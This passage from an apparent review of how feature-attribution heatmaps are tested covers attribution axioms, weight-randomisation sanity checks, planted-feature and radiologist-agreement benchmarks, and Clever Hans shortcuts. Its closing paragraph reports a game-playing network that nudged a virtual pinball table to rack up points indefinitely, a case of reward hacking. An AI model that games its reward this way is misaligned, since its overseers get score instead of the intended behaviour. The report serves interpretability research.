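The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues relies on a method being both complete and linear, so one response is to ask why a method should have these properties. The usual justification is the uniqueness proofs for Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Sarpong and Commey accept that several lists of axioms lead to Integrated Gradients, and that this strengthens the case for it. They add that each of these proofs assumes a particular class of methods and a particular path from the baseline.

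Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, go further and argue that the axioms are too restrictive. They combine completeness for a fixed baseline with linearity and the rule that a feature which never affects the output must score 0. For a smooth model, they show that any method satisfying these axioms returns

φ(x) = ∇f(x₀) × (x − x′) + a remainder

where x′ is the baseline, x₀ is any reference point and the multiplication is feature by feature. The main term is gradient times input, measured from the baseline. With inputs between 0 and 1, the size of the remainder is at most L × d × M/2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's largest curvature and L is how strongly the method's scores can react to a change in the model. In a linear model M is 0, so all such methods agree.

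This bound can hold even when the two methods disagree completely. In the earlier example of x² − x, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0, a complete method gives a score of 0 because the output is 0 at both points, but gradient times input gives 1. The bound allows a gap of up to 2. It also grows with the number of features, and an image has thousands. The result is strong only for nearly linear models, and people most need help understanding highly curved ones.

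Taimeskhanov and Garreau also find that small changes to the axioms produce contradictions. For example, completeness without a baseline requires the scores to sum to the model's output. If a model always outputs 1, its scores must sum to 1, but each score should be 0 because the model uses none of its features.

Their alternative keeps only linearity. They choose scores for very simple functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They then approximate the model by a weighted sum of these boxes and add up the boxes' scores with the same weights. One natural choice makes a feature's score the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others range evenly over all their values. For the two-sign diagnosis network of the previous section, this gives each sign a score of 1 at (1, 1), so the total is 2 although the output is only 1. A sign that is almost absent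 still scores about 0.5, because the score is an average output rather than a change from a baseline. Other choices of box scores give other methods. The framework makes the assumptions easier to see, but the user still has to choose them, and no theorem in the framework shows that the scores can be used to answer questions about recourse or spurious features.

Other researchers have kept the Shapley formula and changed what goes into it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids all known cases of unsatisfactory results, and modifies existing software with little loss of performance. Fixing known failures is worthwhile, but it doesn't prove what a user may infer from a score.

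The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method that scores the internal parts of language models, because the method is neither complete nor linear. It only compares scores with one another, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't affect its calculation, and their sum has no meaning. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make a method good, since one that gave every feature a random number would also fall outside it. It also doesn't remove other obstacles, such as the separate limit on rankings of correlated features that Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility*.

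### Asking the model directly

For a user with a definite question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the much simpler method of running the model on changed inputs and looking at the outputs. In the example with x² − x, evaluating the function at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 shows that the output rises with x near 1, which was not clear from the score of −0.64.

They also prove a guarantee for the spurious-feature question. Suppose that the output can change by at most L times the change in the feature, that the user cares about a window of radius δ, and that variation of size ε is worth detecting. With n evaluations there is a test with

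specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

A constant model never produces two different outputs, so the test never gives a false positive. If the output does vary, it cannot jump to a different value and back instantly, so the feature values that reveal the variation must span an interval of some minimum width. Each random trial has a fixed chance of landing in that interval. With L = 1, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, that chance is 20%, so ten evaluations detect the variation 89% of the time and twenty detect it 99%.

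The guarantee requires a value for L, which is hard to establish for a large network. The number of evaluations also grows exponentially with the number of features the user varies together. Trying only three values of each of ten features, in every combination, takes 59,049 evaluations. That is feasible for a small model with a ten-column table, but not for every combination of pixels in a photograph.

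A narrower question can take much less work to answer. A developer who suspects that a network relies on a watermark can treat the whole mark as one feature, remove it from a few hundred images and count how many predictions change. This test doesn't require a heatmap, though a heatmap may be what raises the suspicion in the first place.

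## Tests that change the network and compare the heatmaps

Researchers can test a heatmap method by keeping the image the same and changing the network. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should change when researchers destroy that learning. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the best-known tests of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for an attribution heatmap). Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed these tests.

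### Random weights and shuffled labels

One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time. The researchers start at the top layer, which produces the class scores, and work down until no trained weights are left, recomputing the heatmap after each step. In a variant, they randomise a single layer and leave the others unchanged. They tested Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, which they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

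The researchers compared the old and new heatmaps by eye and with several measures. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers computed it with signed scores and with their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness and pattern patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. As a check, the researchers also compared real heatmaps with random noise, and every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

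The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights did, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, and its Guided Backpropagation heatmap was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights. Grad-CAM's success depends partly on how similarity is measured. On Inception v3, its structural similarity (SSIM) score stayed about as high as that of Guided Backpropagation.

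The other test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". The researchers trained a network on these labels until it got more than 95% of the training examples right, which it could only do by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

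### Similar pictures from an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no neural network and no training, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles some heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Edges often fall on the object the network has named, so a person who expects the network to use that object may take an edge-like heatmap as confirmation.

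They explain the likeness with a very small network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the surrounding positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform area, these positions are either all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels get the same score. Near an edge, the pattern of active positions changes, so the score changes too. This happens even if the filter is random. The calculation covers only one layer, and they only suggest that something similar happens in deep networks.

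Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps still show edges after random weights replace the network's trained ones. This is stronger evidence against the method than the heatmaps' resemblance to edge maps, which doesn't prove them wrong because a network may well use the edges of objects.

### Why Integrated Gradients looked unchanged

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, as did the heatmap from gradient times input. But the signed rank correlation between the Integrated Gradients heatmap and the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

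Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values or by their distances from the baseline. Random weights scramble the gradients but leave these multipliers unchanged, so the image still shows in the heatmap. Taking absolute values then hides the scrambled signs. Suppose that five pixels score 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and −0.9 with the trained network and 0, 0, 0, −0.3 and 0.8 with a random one. The rank correlation between the two maps is 1 if the signs are removed and −1 if they are kept. If each nonzero score from the random network is equally likely to be positive or negative, the signed correlation averages 0 over the four possible sign combinations.

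Scores that are zero for both networks also keep the correlation high. If the random network's last two scores swap magnitudes, the unsigned correlation only drops from 1 to 0.875, because the three zeros still match. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero under any network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black.

*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) used these two points to answer an earlier workshop paper. That paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that networks with random and trained weights give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on MNIST. The correlation fell to 0.0 when they kept the signs of the scores, and levelled off at about 0.4 when they used absolute values and left out the black pixels. They got almost the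 same figure, 0.42, by multiplying an image by two unrelated lists of random numbers, so the remaining similarity comes from the image. The sum of the scores also fell towards zero as they randomised the network, but rescaling each picture hid this.

The two groups agree about the signed numbers. Sundararajan and Taly say that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy, and that the pictures need more work. The problem remains for someone who sees only an absolute-value heatmap. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives another example, in which the gradient-times-input maps for various digit classes all visibly show a 3 when the input is an image of a 3.

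Later researchers have adjusted the test accordingly. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a weather model and avoids Spearman correlation, because the many scores close to zero would inflate it. It also compares each heatmap with the input, which shows how much of the heatmap the input could account for.

### The verdict depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail this kind of test. An MNIST image contains only a digit. An untrained network may already respond to the digit's strokes, and a correct heatmap for the trained network should highlight them too. The two heatmaps would then be alike even if the method were accurate for both networks. Many ImageNet photographs raise the same problem because they show one object in the centre.

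They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use something that an untrained one has no reason to single out:

- For half of the digits, they deleted the bottom half, and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy on new images.
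- They put two small photographs side by side, one from a group of classes that included espresso and banana, and one from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always that of the photograph from the first group. The network reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. In the example with an espresso and a baboon, the trained network's heatmap had positive scores only on the espresso, while the random network's heatmap had them on both photographs.

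This refutes the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network, but it doesn't show that the method is useful for ordinary pictures. Yona and Greenfeld accept that on standard MNIST its heatmaps hardly differ between trained and random networks, so someone debugging such a network would learn little from them. They conclude that the test may be too weak to help people choose between methods, since both methods pass once the task is suitable. They would rather compare methods on particular tasks where the correct heatmap is known.

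### Noise scores well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that a heatmap should depend on the weights. They object to using the amount of change as a measure of quality. For a patch that appears in two heatmaps A and B, the formula for SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance, which measures how much the two patches rise and fall together. σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the covariance can't be negative, this factor is smallest when the covariance is 0, as it is for two patches of unrelated noise. Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for rank correlation.

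A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random dots each time would score almost perfectly on a randomisation test. Running it twice on the same network would expose it. Plain gradients are harder to judge because they come out the same on every run but, in deep ReLU networks, vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does. When a gradient map changes after randomisation, the similarity measure can't separate the effect of the lost training from that of this noisiness.

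### Randomising the upper layers leaves much intact

Binder and colleagues also question how much the randomisation changes. If the lower layers don't respond to part of an image, the output can't depend on that part, whatever the weights in the layers above. A good heatmap should give that part a score near zero before and after randomisation. They show this by randomising the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave low scores to a lake surface, skin and grass in both cases, and continued to highlight the outline of a fish.

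Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose that a unit with random weights receives two groups of activations, and that each one in the strong group is at least K times as large as any in the weak group. Let r be the number of weak activations for each strong one. If the strong group raises the unit's sum, the probability that the weak group raises it by at least as much is at most

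1/2 − arctan(K/√r)/π

This is about 3% with K = 10 and equally large groups, and 25% with a hundred weak activations for each strong one. Regions that produced strong activations before the randomisation are therefore likely to dominate the new heatmap too.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a copy of the activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful heatmap shouldn't change much if the output has hardly changed.

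These are good reasons not to expect a correlation of zero after randomising the top few layers. They defend Guided Backpropagation less convincingly, because its heatmap for the bone X-ray hardly changed when every layer had random weights.

### Covering parts of the image

Binder and colleagues based their first objection on a conflict between the randomisation test and another test of faithfulness, which is how well the scores match what the model computes. In this other test, the researcher covers the highest-scoring regions and records how far the model's output falls. The faster it falls, the better the heatmap has identified regions that matter to the output.

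Binder and colleagues tested heatmaps from three trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each heatmap, they took the 30 regions with the highest average scores and replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. The patches were 8 pixels wide in one version and 15 in another. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, even though Guided Backpropagation had failed the randomisation test and plain gradients had passed it.

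This result may be less impressive than it seems. Blurring removes fine texture, and Guided Backpropagation highlights edges, so a map of the edges might do well without any information about the network. An edge detector would have been a useful control, but the comparison didn't include one.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses of covering. A partly blurred photograph is unlike the images the network trained on, and a different kind of patch can give a different result. Sarpong and Commey describe the reverse test, which starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring features first. If the heatmap is faithful, the output rises quickly. This test also shows the network unnatural images. Unlike randomisation, though, these tests examine the trained network that people will use.

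The conflict has persisted with newer networks. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports both tests for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. The figures below are averages over 565 photographs. In the covering test, the image's average colour gradually replaced the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels.

| Method | Rank correlation after randomisation (absolute scores) | Similarity of edges after randomisation | Average class score during covering (lower is better) |
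|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.003 | 0.041 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.010 | 0.038 | 7.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.272 | 0.362 | 7.93 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (one version) | 0.165 | 0.300 | 6.88 |
| LIME | 0.248 | 0.861 | 7.68 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.131 | 0.867 | 7.50 |

The plain gradient has the rank correlation closest to zero between its heatmaps before and after the network changes, but it does worst when pixels are covered. Layer-wise relevance propagation keeps more of its original ranking after the change but does best when pixels are covered. SmoothGrad does fairly well on both tests, so they don't always conflict.

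The results for LIME and Kernel SHAP show why one similarity measure is not enough. Their rankings changed a lot, but the edges in their heatmaps hardly did, because the software divides the photograph into super-pixels before running the network. A correlation of zero can also be uninformative. With ResNet-50, the randomised network's output no longer depended on the super-pixels, so both methods returned a uniform map, which counts as zero similarity by convention.

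### Two equivalent networks with different heatmaps

The reverse test changes the network and its inputs in a way that leaves every output the same, so one might expect the heatmap to stay the same too. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built such a pair of networks by adding a constant m to every input and correcting for it in the first layer. If a unit originally computes w·x + b, the new unit has the constant b − w·m and computes

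w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The first network read MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the second read the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Every layer above the first received the same values in both networks, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%.

Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for the two networks. Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation gave different ones. Integrated Gradients gave identical heatmaps when the baseline was a black image (pixel value 0 in the first network and −1 in the second), but different ones when the baseline was zero in both. SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages.

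Suppose a clinic using the two-sign diagnosis network starts recording an absent sign as −1 instead of 0 and a fully present one as 0 instead of 1, and adjusts the network so that its diagnoses stay the same. The patient with both signs is now (0, 0) instead of (1, 1), and the diagnosis is still 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gave each sign 0.5 before the change but now gives each sign 0, because the patient and the baseline are the same point. With the baseline (−1, −1), which represents a patient with neither sign, each sign gets 0.5 again.

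Kindermans and colleagues treat this as a lack of reliability, although the two heatmaps simply have different baselines, because zero means black in the first network and white in the second. That explanation doesn't help a reader who sees only the finished heatmap and can't tell how the software coded the pixels. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data to cancel the shift, but they note that this won't protect against every transformation. People can also deliberately make some explanations misleading without changing the network's predictions.

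Guided Backpropagation passes here because the two networks have the same weights, although it failed the test with random weights. Gradient times input fails here even though its signed scores changed as they should when the weights were randomized, so neither test can replace the other. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) extends the idea from inputs to weights. It changes the weights without changing the function and checks whether conclusions based on their gradients, such as which weights to prune, stay the same.

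### How researchers use the tests now

Many papers now include weight randomisation as a routine check on their own heatmaps. *FedXCrop* (2026), for example, applied it to a classifier of crop diseases, using 40 images from four apple classes. For Grad-CAM, the rank correlation between heatmaps from before and after randomisation fell to 0.39 when the top layer was randomised and to 0.18 when the whole network was. For SmoothGrad, it was still 0.75 after the top layer was randomised and 0.81 after the next block was too, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier blocks were also randomised. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test, and advises caution about its higher rate of pointing at diseased spots.

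That caution is sensible, but the paper also attributes much of the SmoothGrad map to image structure independent of what the classifier learned, which is a stronger claim than the numbers support. The early blocks still had their trained weights when the correlation was high, and the map changed when they lost those weights. The map may depend mostly on what those early blocks had learned, as the argument of Binder and colleagues would predict.

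Whether a heatmap passes can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests heatmaps for a classifier of medical images. After full randomisation, the network's built-in heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests failure, but the two heatmaps shared only 10.9% of their top tenth of patches, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight.

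*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers at a time to compare explanations from networks of different sizes, and shuffles the pixels of the test images. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and uses the randomisation test only alongside other evidence.

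If a method fails the test for a given set of images, networks and similarity measures, its heatmaps in that setting don't reveal whether the randomised layers had learned anything. That makes it a poor tool for finding faults in those layers. Failing doesn't show that the heatmaps highlight the wrong region, since the original and randomised networks may respond to the same one. Passing proves less than failing, and Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient because a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task at hand. Binder and colleagues would use the tests only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass.

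*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes random networks as a standard control for many kinds of explanation, not just heatmaps. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs. The paper describes a similar demonstration using 300 film-review sentences and BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could still predict, to some extent, whether a sentence was positive or negative. Comparing a trained network with random ones removes some of these false discoveries and makes other effects look much smaller. The paper calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well.

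## Heatmaps checked against planted features, specialists and known faults

Randomising a network's weights can show that a heatmap ignores what the network has learned, but not whether the heatmap highlights the right part of an image. To check that, researchers need to know which part the network uses. They can be most certain when they have planted the feature themselves, and are less certain when specialists mark the region that should matter, because the network may have learned to use something else. In a few other cases, a heatmap looked suspicious and further experiments showed what the model was doing.

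### Forcing a network to use a planted feature

Adding a watermark to every image of one class doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. The network might recognise the class by its genuine features, and a heatmap that didn't highlight the watermark would then be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier test, which used photographs of dogs and birds whose backgrounds always matched the labels. A network they trained on those photographs could classify accurately from the background alone or from the animal alone, which undermined the test's premise that a correct heatmap would cover only the background.

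To make sure a network relies on a planted feature, the researchers first randomly change some of the labels. Each image keeps its true label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one, so a network that uses only the original content can't expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the labels are random and the original content doesn't help predict them. The researchers then alter the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to all the positive ones. A network that reaches 95% accuracy must be using the alteration. On 200 test images, random guessing would do that well less than once in 10⁴³ attempts.

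Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species. Each pair had one of five alterations: a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, the researchers calculated how much of the image's total absolute attribution fell inside the altered region. This percentage should be close to 100% whatever the region's size, whereas for a random heatmap it would only match the region's share of the image area.

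None of the methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put close to 100% of its score in the region relevant to the label. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the image. By those averages, a pixel inside the region scored about 3.3 times as much as one outside. That is much better than chance, but almost a third of the score still fell on parts of the picture unrelated to the label.

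The results also depended on the alteration. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the planted feature, but only SHAP's score for watermarks rose consistently with accuracy. SHAP also did better on more conspicuous watermarks. No method reliably found the faint alterations, which a developer is least likely to spot without help.

When r is above 0.5, a network can use both the bird and the alteration, so the correct split of credit between them is less obvious. Zhou and colleagues calculate it by applying the Shapley formula to accuracy. If a network is 50% accurate with neither source of information, 100% accurate with the alteration and at most r accurate with the bird alone, the alteration should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit. With r = 0.8, that is at least 70%. As r rose, SHAP's scores fell for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This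 result is weaker evidence than the coin-flip test, because SHAP divides up the model's output rather than its accuracy, and the two splits needn't match.

The heatmaps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent, although its absence is just as good a clue to the negative class. To see one reason, let w be 1 if the watermark is present and 0 if not, and let the network's output for the negative class be 1 − w. On an image without a watermark, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives w a score of 0, because the input and the baseline are the same. *What is Missing?* (2026) proposes also computing the heatmap for a class on images from other classes. On an image with the watermark, w gets a score of −1 for the negative class, which shows that the watermark counts against that class.

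Other planted-feature tests involve different trade-offs. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared pairs of models and pairs of inputs, and found that some methods are more likely than others to credit features that don't matter. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses entirely synthetic settings, which makes the correct answer more certain, but the paper acknowledges that these settings may look primitive next to real images and the networks trained on them.

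### Features that the user does not suspect

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, who knew where to look for the planted feature, a developer checking a new network usually doesn't know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed the tests in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* for that situation. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The network had to sort the hand X-rays by age group, and the tag marked those of children who had not reached puberty.

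To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it moved more than 85% of these images to the tagged class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10% for every class and every planted feature. They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means that two pictures are identical. The table shows their results for the tag in hand X-rays.

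| Heatmaps compared | Better if | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | high | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks, both on a tagged image | low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
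| Faulty and sound networks, both on an untagged image | low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less, when the network ignored it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient even scored higher for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate a network but doesn't prove that it is faulty. Guided Backpropagation located the tag best but also gave the strongest false alarms, as expected of a method that tends to trace edges. With the blurred background, all four methods did poorly on every measure.

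The last row represents a developer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal the fault in this case. The figure for Guided Backpropagation supports this, but the others are in the range they describe as weak similarity, so those heatmaps did differ from a sound network's. But the difference is of little use, because nothing in it points to a tag that isn't in the picture, and a developer rarely has a sound network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to score explanations when the spurious feature is unknown and argues that some of them may be effective.

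Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been warned about spurious features, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps seem to have made people less confident, but not enough for them to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, the median with SmoothGrad was also 3.

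*Feature salience* (2026) argues that heatmaps are driven by how conspicuous a feature is, not by how much it reveals about the label. If so, a heatmap may falsely flag a watermark simply because it has high contrast. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before anyone relies on a heatmap, developers train networks that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. Adebayo's results suggest also training a network that ignores the feature and checking that the method does not highlight it.

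### Heatmaps for objects that are not in the picture

Vision-language models allow another test with a known answer. CLIP, a widely used example, turns an image and a phrase each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores their match by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. A user can request a heatmap for any phrase, including "cat" on a photograph of a dog. No region shows a cat, so one might expect a blank heatmap.

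Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, compared heatmaps for phrases that named the main object in a photograph with heatmaps for phrases that named something absent. They used 4,276 photographs in which people had outlined the main object, and applied five heatmap methods to CLIP, a similar model called SigLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They measured intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the outline, divided by the total area they cover. The heatmaps for absent objects matched the real object's outline almost as well, averaging 40.1% compared with 48.2% when the phrase named the real object.

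The explanation lies in the embeddings. Suppose that the photograph shows an object A, that the user asks for an absent object B, and that θ is the angle between the embeddings of the two names. If a heatmap depends linearly on the phrase's embedding, then

heatmap(B) = cos θ × heatmap(A) + a remainder

The remainder comes from the part of B's embedding that has nothing in common with A's. Bilgiç and colleagues computed cos θ for all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names and found that it was never zero and averaged 0.59. If the remainder were negligible, the heatmap for a typical absent object would be a copy of the true one at 59% strength, and the usual rescaling would make the two look identical.

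This is only a partial explanation. Several of the methods are not exactly linear, and the correlation between cos θ and the amount of false highlighting was modest, between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the method.

These heatmaps, which Bilgiç and colleagues call hallucinations, may accurately reflect the model. A dog's fur and ears may raise the image's match with "cat", and a heatmap of that match should then cover the dog. It is a mistake to conclude from such a heatmap that the model has detected a cat.

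They correct for this by removing from the phrase's embedding whatever it shares with a list of related words. With one such list, the overlap rose to 51.6% for objects in the photograph but stayed at about 40% for absent ones, so the correction mainly improved the correct heatmaps and did little to remove the false ones.

They also tested the correction on 200 people from 21 countries. Each person saw 30 heatmaps over photographs with at least two objects, and one more as an attention check. Without knowing the phrase, they had to say whether the model was focusing on one object, the other or neither. The correction significantly increased their accuracy, their confidence and their trust in the heatmaps. But the word list in this experiment held only the two objects in the photograph and one absent object, so it gave the correction the names that people were choosing between. Someone who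 doesn't know what is in an image would have to use a broader list.

How well a method does also depends on the metric. The share of the total score, which Zhou and colleagues used, penalises faint speckle across the background that a viewer might hardly notice. Intersection over union ignores how bright a pixel is once it counts as highlighted. In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) tested different methods and metrics and concluded that existing metrics don't compare heatmaps fairly because each has hidden assumptions. They also found that heatmaps give too little information about why a network is accurate, how it relates one class to another and how changes to an image affect it.

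### Agreement with radiologists

Medical researchers often want to know whether a heatmap highlights a real disease. They can't plant one, so they compare the heatmap with regions that specialists have marked. One benchmark tested seven methods this way, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, on a test set of 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and support devices like pacemakers. Three other radiologists drew their own outlines, which set the human standard.

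Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than the three radiologists'. Its brightest point also fell inside the finding 29% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap in overlap varied widely between findings. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but more than twice as high as theirs for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Radiologists often disagree about where such findings end, and even for an enlarged heart, where they did best, their overlap with the reference was only 0.72 out of 1.

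Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings. The researchers suspect its coarse grid is the cause, since 14 by 14 cells had to cover X-rays typically about 2,000 pixels wide. The heatmaps often merged separate patches of disease into one large blob. They agreed better with the radiologists when the network was more confident, although the correlation over all ten findings was only 0.285.

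Poor agreement doesn't show that a heatmap is wrong about the network. The network in this benchmark scored 0.969 at detecting support devices in X-rays, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, yet the heatmap's brightest point landed on the device only 35.5% of the time. The network may have relied on something else in the image, which the heatmap correctly highlighted, or it may have used the device while the heatmap highlighted the wrong place. Both the network and the heatmap may also have been at fault. The researchers say that their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and they warn that a hospital might reject a sound network because of a bad heatmap.

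The radiologists' outlines may also be the wrong standard, because they mark the full extent of each finding and a network may need only part of it. In a pneumothorax, where air has leaked around the lung, radiologists look for places where the normal lung pattern is missing, and most heatmaps are poor at showing absences.

Good agreement is not conclusive either. A program that ignored the network and always highlighted the heart would do well on enlarged hearts. Zhou and colleagues point out more generally that agreement with people supports a heatmap's plausibility, not its faithfulness.

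Agreement still matters to the specialists who use the heatmaps. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) reports seven radiologists' views on heatmaps for a muscle disease. On a scale from 0 to 1, the heatmaps' agreement with individual radiologists ranged from 0.05 to 0.41, while the radiologists' agreement with reference outlines ranged from 0.47 to 0.97. The radiologists complained that the highlighting was too broad, missed some areas and favoured one side of the body.

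### The horse pictures and the COVID-19 X-rays

Heatmaps have nevertheless exposed real faults. Researchers often name such faults after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face.

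The best-known example also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two highly accurate classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises an image by statistics of its small patches. Layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the neural network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier concentrated on the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming the source of the picture. People often retell this story as if the neural network were the faulty model.

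A heatmap may highlight a conspicuous tag that the model ignores, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the photographs to check whether the classifiers relied on it. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

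They also examined a neural network that played a pinball video game. Its heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. Recordings of the games confirmed that the network was nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch, scoring points indefinitely.

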